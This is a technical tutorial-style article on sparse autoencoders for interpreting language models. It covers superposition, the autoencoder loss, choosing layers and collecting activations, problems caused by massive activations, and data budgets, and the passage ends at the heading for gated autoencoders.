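# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: uses, limits and training choices

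## What a sparse autoencoder is and what problem it addresses

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the model computes for a word and rewrites it as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each of the remaining entries stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text, a legal citation or an apostrophe. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. The first papers applying the method to language models date from 2023, and the literature has grown quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies.

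### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total this produces from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

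An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one place inside it, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers, has 36 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A thousand-token document therefore produces 36,000 activations from the residual stream alone, or about 147 million unlabeled numbers.

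### Neurons with several meanings

A natural way to start interpreting a language model is to look at single neurons, the units inside its MLPs. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has some neurons that respond to curves and little else. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and you learn very little from knowing that one is active.

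The residual stream is even harder to interpret because its individual coordinates have no special status. In principle, someone could rotate the whole stream and adjust every weight that reads from or writes to it to compensate. The model would behave identically, even though every coordinate had changed.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the explanation that most later work adopted. A feature, in their sense, is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that the further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, since two directions picked at random in such a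 space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size (a right angle would give 0). According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference: when one feature is active, every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it looks slightly active or slightly suppressed, and the errors add up if many features are active together. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

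Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network squeezed a set of made-up features through a smaller number of dimensions and tried to recover them. Every feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. When the features were nearly always nonzero, the trained networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later as triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. This happened only when the output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which findings would generalise to real networks.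 A year later, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of superposition in real language models, alongside neurons with a single meaning.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for the superposition hypothesis than they seem, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though the network has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried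 hard to train networks that would be readable from the start. Because of this argument and the failure of those attempts, they decided to decompose ordinary networks after training instead.

The superposition hypothesis has been in dispute since October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, that its late layers looked incoherent because of faults in the architecture and weak tools, and that most neurons in modern models are readable as they stand. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but it carries some weight because Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If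 Linsefors is right, the original motive for sparse autoencoders still applies to the residual stream, where many of them are trained, but not to the MLP neurons on which Bricken and colleagues trained theirs.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. An observer sees only the sum. Recovering the directions and the amounts from many such sums is an old problem, sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a cheap, approximate way of solving it. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers it computes

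$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

and training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has $m$ rows, one for each latent (a unit of the autoencoder), and $m$ is the autoencoder's width. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives a score, which is high when $x$ points the same way as the row. The bias $b_{enc}$ raises or lowers that score, and $\sigma$, in the simplest case a ReLU, sets negative scores to zero. The result is the code $f$, a list of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of $f$, sums the results and adds a constant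 vector, $b_{dec}$.

The first term in the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $S(f)$, grows with the amount of activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. The papers of 2023 used the sum of the entries of $f$ as the penalty, while many later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Without a penalty or limit like these, an autoencoder with $2n$ latents could copy every activation perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. That code would explain nothing because it would only restate the coordinates. The Qwen-Scope autoencoders for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 latents, 16 times the size of the activation, and at most 50 or 100 of them are active on a token, depending on the version.

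Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary learning algorithms but chose the autoencoder for two reasons. It can handle billions of activations, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in an activation that the model's own layers could not access, whereas the encoder, like an MLP layer, is little more than a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity.

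Most papers use "feature" both for something the language model represents and for a latent, which is a unit the autoencoder learned in training. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, distinguish the two in their notation and aim to find, for every true feature of the network, a decoder direction close to it. The loss contains no term for that goal, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Their results show how latents and features can differ. One latent in a small model responded to some apostrophes, and subtracting it from the residual stream mainly made a following "s" less likely, as one would expect for "let's" or a possessive. A second latent covered cases like "they'll" and a third covered cases like "won't". The model may have one apostrophe feature, three, or some other set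 that divides these cases differently, and the autoencoder's code alone is not enough to determine which.

### A worked example with three directions

Take three features whose directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, have length 1 and lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5. Suppose that $\sigma$ is a ReLU and that training has gone as well as possible, so that the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are exactly $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the biases are zero.

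| Features active at strength 1 | Inputs to the ReLU | Code | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | Exact |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Right direction, half the right size |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Exact, but the code is wrong |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so two dimensions can hold three features. When two are active, each matching row gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, so the code contains the right pair but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero. The autoencoder reconstructs this activation perfectly but misses every feature, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the code is right.

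Retuning the encoder would not fix the case with two features, because no encoder made of one matrix, one bias vector and a ReLU can give the correct code for each feature alone and also for every pair. A slower algorithm that searched for sparse codes would find the correct code, (1, 1, 0), because it is the sparsest non-negative code that reproduces the activation.

This matters more when features often occur together. If each of the three is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the encoder is right on nearly all of them. If each is present on half of inputs, that share drops to 43%. In a real model, the interference between two directions can be far weaker than a half, but far more directions can interfere.

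### From sparse coding to the doubts of 2025

The idea comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to model how the visual cortex represents images. Cunningham and colleagues trace their method to that work and to a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. Two papers appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, and found that a language model could describe the latents better than single coordinates of the residual stream or the output of older decompositions such as principal component analysis. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost disappeared by the last one. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked on a transformer with one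 layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations and studied one set of 4,096 latents closely.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in 2024. The latents they reported included one for sycophantic praise and one for the thought that humans have flaws. Google DeepMind also applied the method to its open Gemma 2 models that year. Doubts emerged in 2025, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists them: results that depend heavily on the random starting point and on settings, general latents that fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, poor generalisation, and disappointing performance on practical tasks. In the paper's own experiments, autoencoders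 with partly random, frozen weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests. Developers have continued to build sparse autoencoders, and Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, includes them for every layer of seven models.

### Detecting, changing and discovering

People want three things from these latents, and for the first two there are simpler tools that need no autoencoder.

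Sparse autoencoders can be used to detect a known concept, such as toxicity in text, from a language model's activations. This works if one of the autoencoder's latents is active on toxic text and inactive elsewhere. The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and classifies the concept as present when the sum passes a threshold.

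Another is steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, or suppressing one, while it runs. In symbols, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the original activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, negative for suppression. The direction can be a latent's decoder direction. For example, when a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen Team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. The direction can also be a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation on positive examples of a concept minus the average on negative ones. Computing this vector takes only those two sets of examples, and it can also be used to detect the concept.

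The remaining use is discovering patterns that nobody specified in advance. Bricken and colleagues hoped from the start that a good decomposition could show what a network had learned from its data, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat exploratory discovery as a separate use from predicting a known target. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. It maps the 16,384 latents of one Gemma autoencoder, with labels written by a language model, and a large share of them turned out to concern programming. Someone using a linear probe or a difference-in-means vector would have needed to collect examples of code first. An autoencoder trains on unlabelled activations, so it can reveal a concept for which nobody had thought to collect examples.

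## Choosing the layer and collecting the activations

Anyone can download sparse autoencoders from several suites, including Qwen-Scope, so it's worth checking for a suitable one before training another.

### Downloading or training

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and on a few layers of a third. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and its activations filled about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of disk. Training a single autoencoder takes far less computing power. One with about 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, an old Google processor. At that speed, training on the 8 billion activations they used for this width takes about a day, plus the time needed to run the language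 model to produce them.

Other groups have covered newer models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cover the Gemma 3 family in *Gemma Scope 2*, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a suite called Qwen3-Instruct SAE in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses Llama Scope in its experiments, lists Llama Scope's widths but no target for its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In the table below, a base model has been trained only to continue text, while a chat model has been trained further to follow instructions.

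| Suite | Language models | Layers and sites | Width | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, base and chat | Every layer; residual stream, MLP output, attention output | 16k or 256k at every layer; 16k to 1m at four layers (1m for the residual stream only) | 10 or 100 at every layer; 10, 50 or 150 at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B; all base except Qwen3.5-27B | Every layer; residual stream | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 |
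| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | 32k or 128k | No target listed |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer and all three sites for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream at layers 0 to 8 for 8B | 16k or 65k (for 1.7B) | 80 or 160 (for 1.7B) |

You can use a downloaded autoencoder if a released suite covers your model at the layer and site you need, and if the text you want to analyse resembles the text the suite was trained on. Each autoencoder is made for one layer and site in one model, so a Qwen3-8B autoencoder won't work on Llama, and a layer 12 autoencoder won't work at layer 20. If you have fine-tuned a model that a suite covers, it makes sense to start from the released autoencoder and train it a little further. You need to train from scratch if no suite covers your model, or if you are studying the training method itself.

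The weights that He and colleagues promised "in the coming months" may not be out yet, so it is worth checking before planning to use them. Gemma Scope 2 offers the middle L0 setting at only four layers per model. On its download page, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the folders with names ending in "_all" cover every layer but offer fewer settings. *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers of Qwen3-8B from 1 to 36, while the two Gemma suites and Qwen3-Instruct SAE count from 0.

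### Residual stream, MLP output or attention output

An autoencoder trained on a layer's attention output or MLP output shows what that component adds to the residual stream. One trained on the residual stream after the layer shows what information is available to all later layers, whichever layer added it. The residual stream is the natural place to start for detecting a concept or steering, because the concept may have entered the stream many layers earlier. The outputs of individual components are more useful for tracing how the model computes something.

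"Attention output" can mean different activations in different papers. Lieberum and colleagues take it before the last matrix that maps it into the residual stream, while He and colleagues take it afterwards.

The two groups also seem to disagree about which site is hardest to reconstruct. Both tested this by replacing the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the next-token prediction loss rose. Lieberum and colleagues found that it rose most for the residual stream, as did McDougall and colleagues in Gemma 3. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it, so even a large error there does little harm. He and colleagues, however, found that attention outputs were the worst in Qwen3-1.7B.

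The different attention sites may account for some of this disagreement, but the scoring method could matter more. He and colleagues describe their score as how much of the model's original performance is recovered. Suppose this means the share of the loss increase from deleting the activation that the autoencoder avoids. As an invented example, say that deleting one attention output raises the loss by 0.02 and deleting the residual stream raises it by 8. An autoencoder that adds 0.005 to the loss at the attention output has recovered 75%, while one that adds 0.2 at the residual stream has recovered 97.5%. The residual stream is then worse by Lieberum's measure but better by He's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

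### Finding the right layer

How much of the model's performance an autoencoder recovers also depends on the layer. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0. The residual-stream and MLP autoencoders of He and colleagues recovered most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1. Recovery fell markedly in layers 2 to 4, then improved gradually through to the last layer. The researchers suggest that early layers hold simple local properties, that layers 2 to 4 mix these, and that later representations are more stable. This is a guess, but the dip appears at both sites, so a fault in one set of autoencoders is a less likely cause.

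I wouldn't choose a layer by recovery alone, because an activation can be easy to reconstruct but uninteresting. In the first layers, the residual stream still contains little more than the identity of the token and its neighbours. An autoencoder trained there may reconstruct it very well but have no latent for sarcasm, because the model hasn't yet computed whether the text is sarcastic.

If you know which concept you want to study, a better method is to train a linear probe for it at every layer, then train the autoencoder on the layer where the probe does best. An, Yang and colleagues did this for spatial reasoning in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026). They gave puzzles such as "B is left of A, C is behind B" to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and trained probes to predict the relative position of two objects from the activations. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best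 probe for the English puzzles was at layer 19, where it explained 37% of the variation in position. Probes did worse in earlier layers, and much worse in the last few. Probing all the layers took 30 to 45 minutes, while training one autoencoder for one layer and one task took two to three hours.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, An and colleagues altered puzzles about following a series of movements and swapped in the resulting activations. The swaps changed the answers most in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. The probes for this task also peaked at roughly layers 14 to 18, although the paper gives the peak as layer 16 in one place and layer 20 in another. It also gives layer 31 as the best layer in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. I trust the general shape of these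 curves more than the exact numbers.

Other work also supports choosing a layer near the middle of the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got their most reliable probes for harmful requests at layer 20 of 42 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. When there is no concept to probe for, as in open-ended discovery, researchers usually choose a layer between halfway and three-quarters of the way through. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of autoencoders at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, so the layers at 50% and 65% are sensible places to start for Gemma 3.

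Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, object to choosing a single layer at all, because a model may settle one token early and another late. Their method chooses a layer for each token. If $J$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the next token and $h_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, each layer gets the score

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} J \cdot h_l$$

which estimates how much $J$ would fall if someone set $h_l$ to zero. They take the activation from the highest-scoring layer for each token and train one autoencoder on the resulting mixture. (They also standardise the scores across layers before choosing, to stop differences in gradient size from biasing the choice. But subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by another can't change which one is highest.)

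On Llama 3.2 1B, putting ScopeSAE's reconstructions back into the model lowered the loss by 0.20, with 64 latents active per token, while an ordinary autoencoder at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. A lower loss is surprising for a lossy copy, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the reconstruction removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. But their main experiments use the true next token to choose which layer to replace. The activation itself doesn't depend on that token, but the choice of layer does, which is an advantage the fixed-layer autoencoders don't have. The method also needs a backward pass through the language model for every piece of text. The idea is interesting, but I wouldn't yet use it instead of a fixed layer.

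### From text to training data

With a layer and site chosen, collection goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose the text and set some of it aside for testing. Most projects use general web text, such as the Pile or FineWeb.
2. Split each document into tokens separately and cut it to a fixed length. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) has a typical recipe for Gemma 2 2B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per document.
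3. Run the language model on the text with its weights frozen. A hook, which is a small function that the software calls whenever the model reaches a given point, copies the activation there. The run can stop at that layer, since nothing later matters.
4. Throw away the activations of padding (filler that makes short documents as long as the others in a batch) and of the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document. In most models a token can only draw on earlier ones, so a start token has exactly the same activation in every document, and the autoencoder has nothing to learn from seeing it again.
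5. Rescale the activations.
6. Shuffle them, so that each training batch mixes many documents.
7. Feed them straight to the autoencoder or write them to disk.

Rescaling matters because activations can be hundreds of times larger in one layer than in another, and the reconstruction error grows with the square of their size while the sparsity penalty doesn't. A penalty that works at layer 5 could be far too weak at layer 25. Lieberum and colleagues divide every activation from a given layer and site by one constant $c$, chosen so that the average squared length becomes 1. After training, they fold the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that it works on raw activations. One way is to divide $W_{enc}$ by $c$ and multiply $W_{dec}$ and $b_{dec}$ by $c$. Anyone who downloads an autoencoder without the constant folded in has to apply it themselves.

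Shuffling is necessary because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Without it, a batch of 4,096 could come from just four long documents, and the autoencoder would adjust to a few topics in one step and to different ones in the next. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within buckets of about a million activations, or around a thousand documents of 1,024 tokens each. They suspected that a perfect shuffle wouldn't do much better, but hadn't checked this systematically.

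### Storing activations or recomputing them

The size of the stored data is easy to work out. Activations with 4,096 dimensions, at 2 bytes per number, come to

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

for 500 million tokens, or about 4.1 terabytes for a single layer and site. All 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 131 terabytes. The text itself, stored as token numbers of 4 bytes each, takes up only 2 gigabytes.

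Recomputing the activations takes relatively little compute. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so 500 million tokens need $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second can do this in under six hours. For one or two autoencoders, it is simplest to stream the activations by running the model on some text, filling a buffer, training on it, and refilling it.

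Storing activations becomes more worthwhile when several training runs use the same ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoder designs on 500 million tokens at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths and three levels of sparsity. If they trained every combination, they had 30 autoencoders that could all read the same 4.1 terabytes of activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They stored 4 bytes per number, which came to about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B.

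The disk also has to be fast, because an autoencoder does so little computation per activation that a single training run on Gemma 2 9B could use more than a gibibyte of data per second. Lieberum and colleagues handled this by having several training runs share one server and one buffer. They recommend streaming for anyone whose disk is too small or too slow, and for anyone who knows all the settings in advance, since one pass through the model can then supply every autoencoder.

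### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLP layers write these values, which seem to mark a token as an attention sink, a place where attention heads can put weight harmlessly. Heads need a sink because the weights they give to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens has useful information.

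Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed in November how much trouble this causes. They trained autoencoders on ten models. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the activations lay along a single direction, which is the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

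$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w \times \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w) \times \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose that outliers account for 95% of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly, but it loses 30% of everything else. The total FVU is only $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$, or 1.5%, even though nearly a third of what researchers want to study is missing. The gap was even wider on Qwen2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

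Outliers also harm training, because the loss gives them the same disproportionate weight. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of the models pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation. The set of latents that represents the dominant direction also varies between training runs.

One easy fix is to drop the first token, which in Llama 3.1 8B cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. But in Qwen2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur later in the text. Discarding activations whose length exceeds a cutoff is more dependable. The Qwen Team did this for Qwen-Scope but didn't report the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on the released autoencoders. Each removed only about 0.8% of activations.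 The FVU outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total FVU with all tokens included, but nearly equal to it once the outliers were removed.

The autoencoder is never trained on the tokens that filtering discards, so its output for them means little. If you use Qwen-Scope, you should skip those tokens too, and certainly not put their reconstructions back into the model, because attention depends on their activations. Delisle and Tan propose a bypass that avoids this problem. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add that part back to the output. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models they tested.

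Not every model needs the bypass. It changed little in the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction held 70% to 78% of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, that direction held more than 90% at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last layer. In the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites, the FVU is almost the same with or without the dominant direction, while in Gemma Scope 2 the FVU without it is typically about twice the reported value. You can measure how much variance the direction holds in your own model from a sample of activations. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 to estimate the direction. Anyone who finds that it holds most of the variance should report the FVU without it.

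### Training for chat models

An autoencoder trained on web pages may have no latents for things that happen only in conversation, such as the model refusing a request. Smith and colleagues faced this possibility when autoencoders performed disappointingly at detecting harmful requests. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained on that model's activations, but the text was web documents formatted as user messages and included none of the model's own replies.

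Smith and colleagues compared two remedies: training new autoencoders entirely on conversations, and continuing to train the existing ones on a smaller number of conversations. Both improved detection by about the same amount. Several variations made no clear difference, including starting from an earlier point in the original training and resetting some of the latents so they could learn something new, though resetting did seem to make latents harder to label. They therefore recommend the option that needs the least training, which is finetuning an autoencoder trained on ordinary text on some chat data. This closed only about half of the gap to a linear probe, so training on the wrong text was at most part of the problem. These results come from one model and mostly from one task, and noise could have hidden small differences between the methods.

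McDougall and colleagues followed the recommendation for Gemma Scope 2. They took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and finetuned every base-model autoencoder on the results. This training is a reason to prefer their suite for work on chat behaviour. Despite its name, Qwen3-Instruct SAE was trained on activations from chat models processing educational web pages, and the Qwen Team used pretraining text even for the one chat model in Qwen-Scope. Those autoencoders may still have useful latents for chat behaviours such as refusals, but their training data contained few examples of them.

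### How many activations are enough

The number of activations used to train an autoencoder varies by a factor of thousands. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion per autoencoder, Bhalla and colleagues 500 million, and Delisle and Tan 5 million, which they sampled repeatedly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the difference matters by training four autoencoder designs on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million activations, and comparing each result with an autoencoder trained on 500 million.

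The small budgets did well by most measures. Reconstruction was only slightly worse at 5 million than at 500 million, and very close at 25 million. How well a single latent picked out a known concept barely changed. Scores for how well a written label predicts a latent's activity went up in some configurations and down in others.

The results were different for the latents themselves. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in the small-data autoencoder with one in the 500-million reference, and counted the two as the same only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the percentage of latents in Gemma 2 2B that met this threshold. BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the largest latent activations across a batch.

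| Activations used | ReLU autoencoder | BatchTopK autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as one trained on a hundred times more data while sharing few of its latents. If you only want inputs for a classifier, 25 or 50 million activations may be plenty, but to publish a claim about a particular latent you need many more, and probably a second training run to check whether the latent appears again.

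I'm cautious about the percentages because even two runs on identical data learn partly different latents, so the maximum is well below 100%. The paper also says that the number of training steps stayed fixed and that training used each activation once. Both can't be true of a run with 5 million activations, so some of the effect may come from shorter training.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for variety, by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already selected. This favoured long activations. The 5 million chosen from Gemma 2 2B were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. The resulting latents were easier to label in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. A random sample is the safer default, particularly in a model with massive activations, where the farthest points are likely to be the outliers you were trying to remove.

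An and colleagues went far below these budgets, training autoencoders with 114,688 latents each for Qwen2.5-7B on between 300,000 and 420,000 tokens, or fewer than four tokens per latent. Even the widest autoencoders in Gemma Scope, with about a million latents, had some 15,000 tokens per latent. An and colleagues' ratio makes the shortage of data look a little worse than it is, because nearly 300 latents were active on each token, so an average latent was active on several hundred tokens or more. But all of those tokens came from 2,000 puzzles built from templates, and training stopped after 300 to 400 steps, before the learning rate had finished its planned 1,000-step warm-up.

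Removing the top spatial latents lowered the model's accuracy at following movements by 14.5%, while removing others had a negligible effect. But An and colleagues also draw conclusions from which latents appear, for example that different spatial tasks share only 12% to 18% of them and that different languages rely on different ones. With so little data, a second training run might well produce different latents and overlaps. The explained variance of 0.9996 they report for one task offers little reassurance, since Delisle and Tan reached the same figure on Qwen2.5-7B with a third of the remaining variance unexplained.

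## How the training objective keeps the code sparse

Gradient descent can't directly use the natural sparsity penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for every active latent. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but a tiny adjustment almost never changes how many latents are active, so the penalty has a slope of zero nearly everywhere. The designs below get around this in different ways.

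Most of them start from the encoder's scores, now usually with $b_{dec}$ subtracted from the activation first:

$$z = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}$$

The designs differ in how they turn each latent's score, $z_i$, into its entry in the code, $f_i$, and in what they add to the squared error.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The ReLU autoencoders of 2023 used the sum of the code's entries, its L1 norm, as the penalty:

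$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

This has a usable slope, but it charges for the size of a latent's activity as well as its presence. Suppose that an activation contains one feature of true size 1, and that a latent has exactly the right decoder direction, of length 1. If the latent's value is $a$, the loss is

$$(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(1 - a) + \lambda$, to zero gives $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the best value is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too small even though the autoencoder has found the right direction. This bias is called shrinkage. For a feature of size $s$ the best value is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from every feature larger than 0.1 and sets smaller ones to zero, so a feature of size 0.2 is halved and one of size 0.05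 disappears.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these values were on average higher than the encoder's own, as the derivation predicts. But correcting the encoder's values closed only part of the gap between ReLU autoencoders and TopK, a better design, so ReLU autoencoders must also have worse directions or activate the wrong latents.

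*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with ReLU activations. A latent's score is high when its feature is present, but interference from other features often leaves it slightly above zero when the feature is absent. With a ReLU, the only way to remove these false activations is to lower the latent's bias, which also reduces the genuine activations by the same amount.

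Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser. Halving every entry of the code and doubling every decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, and training could repeat this indefinitely. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by resetting each decoder column to length 1 after every step. A later alternative multiplies each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column, so this rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

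### Gated autoencoders

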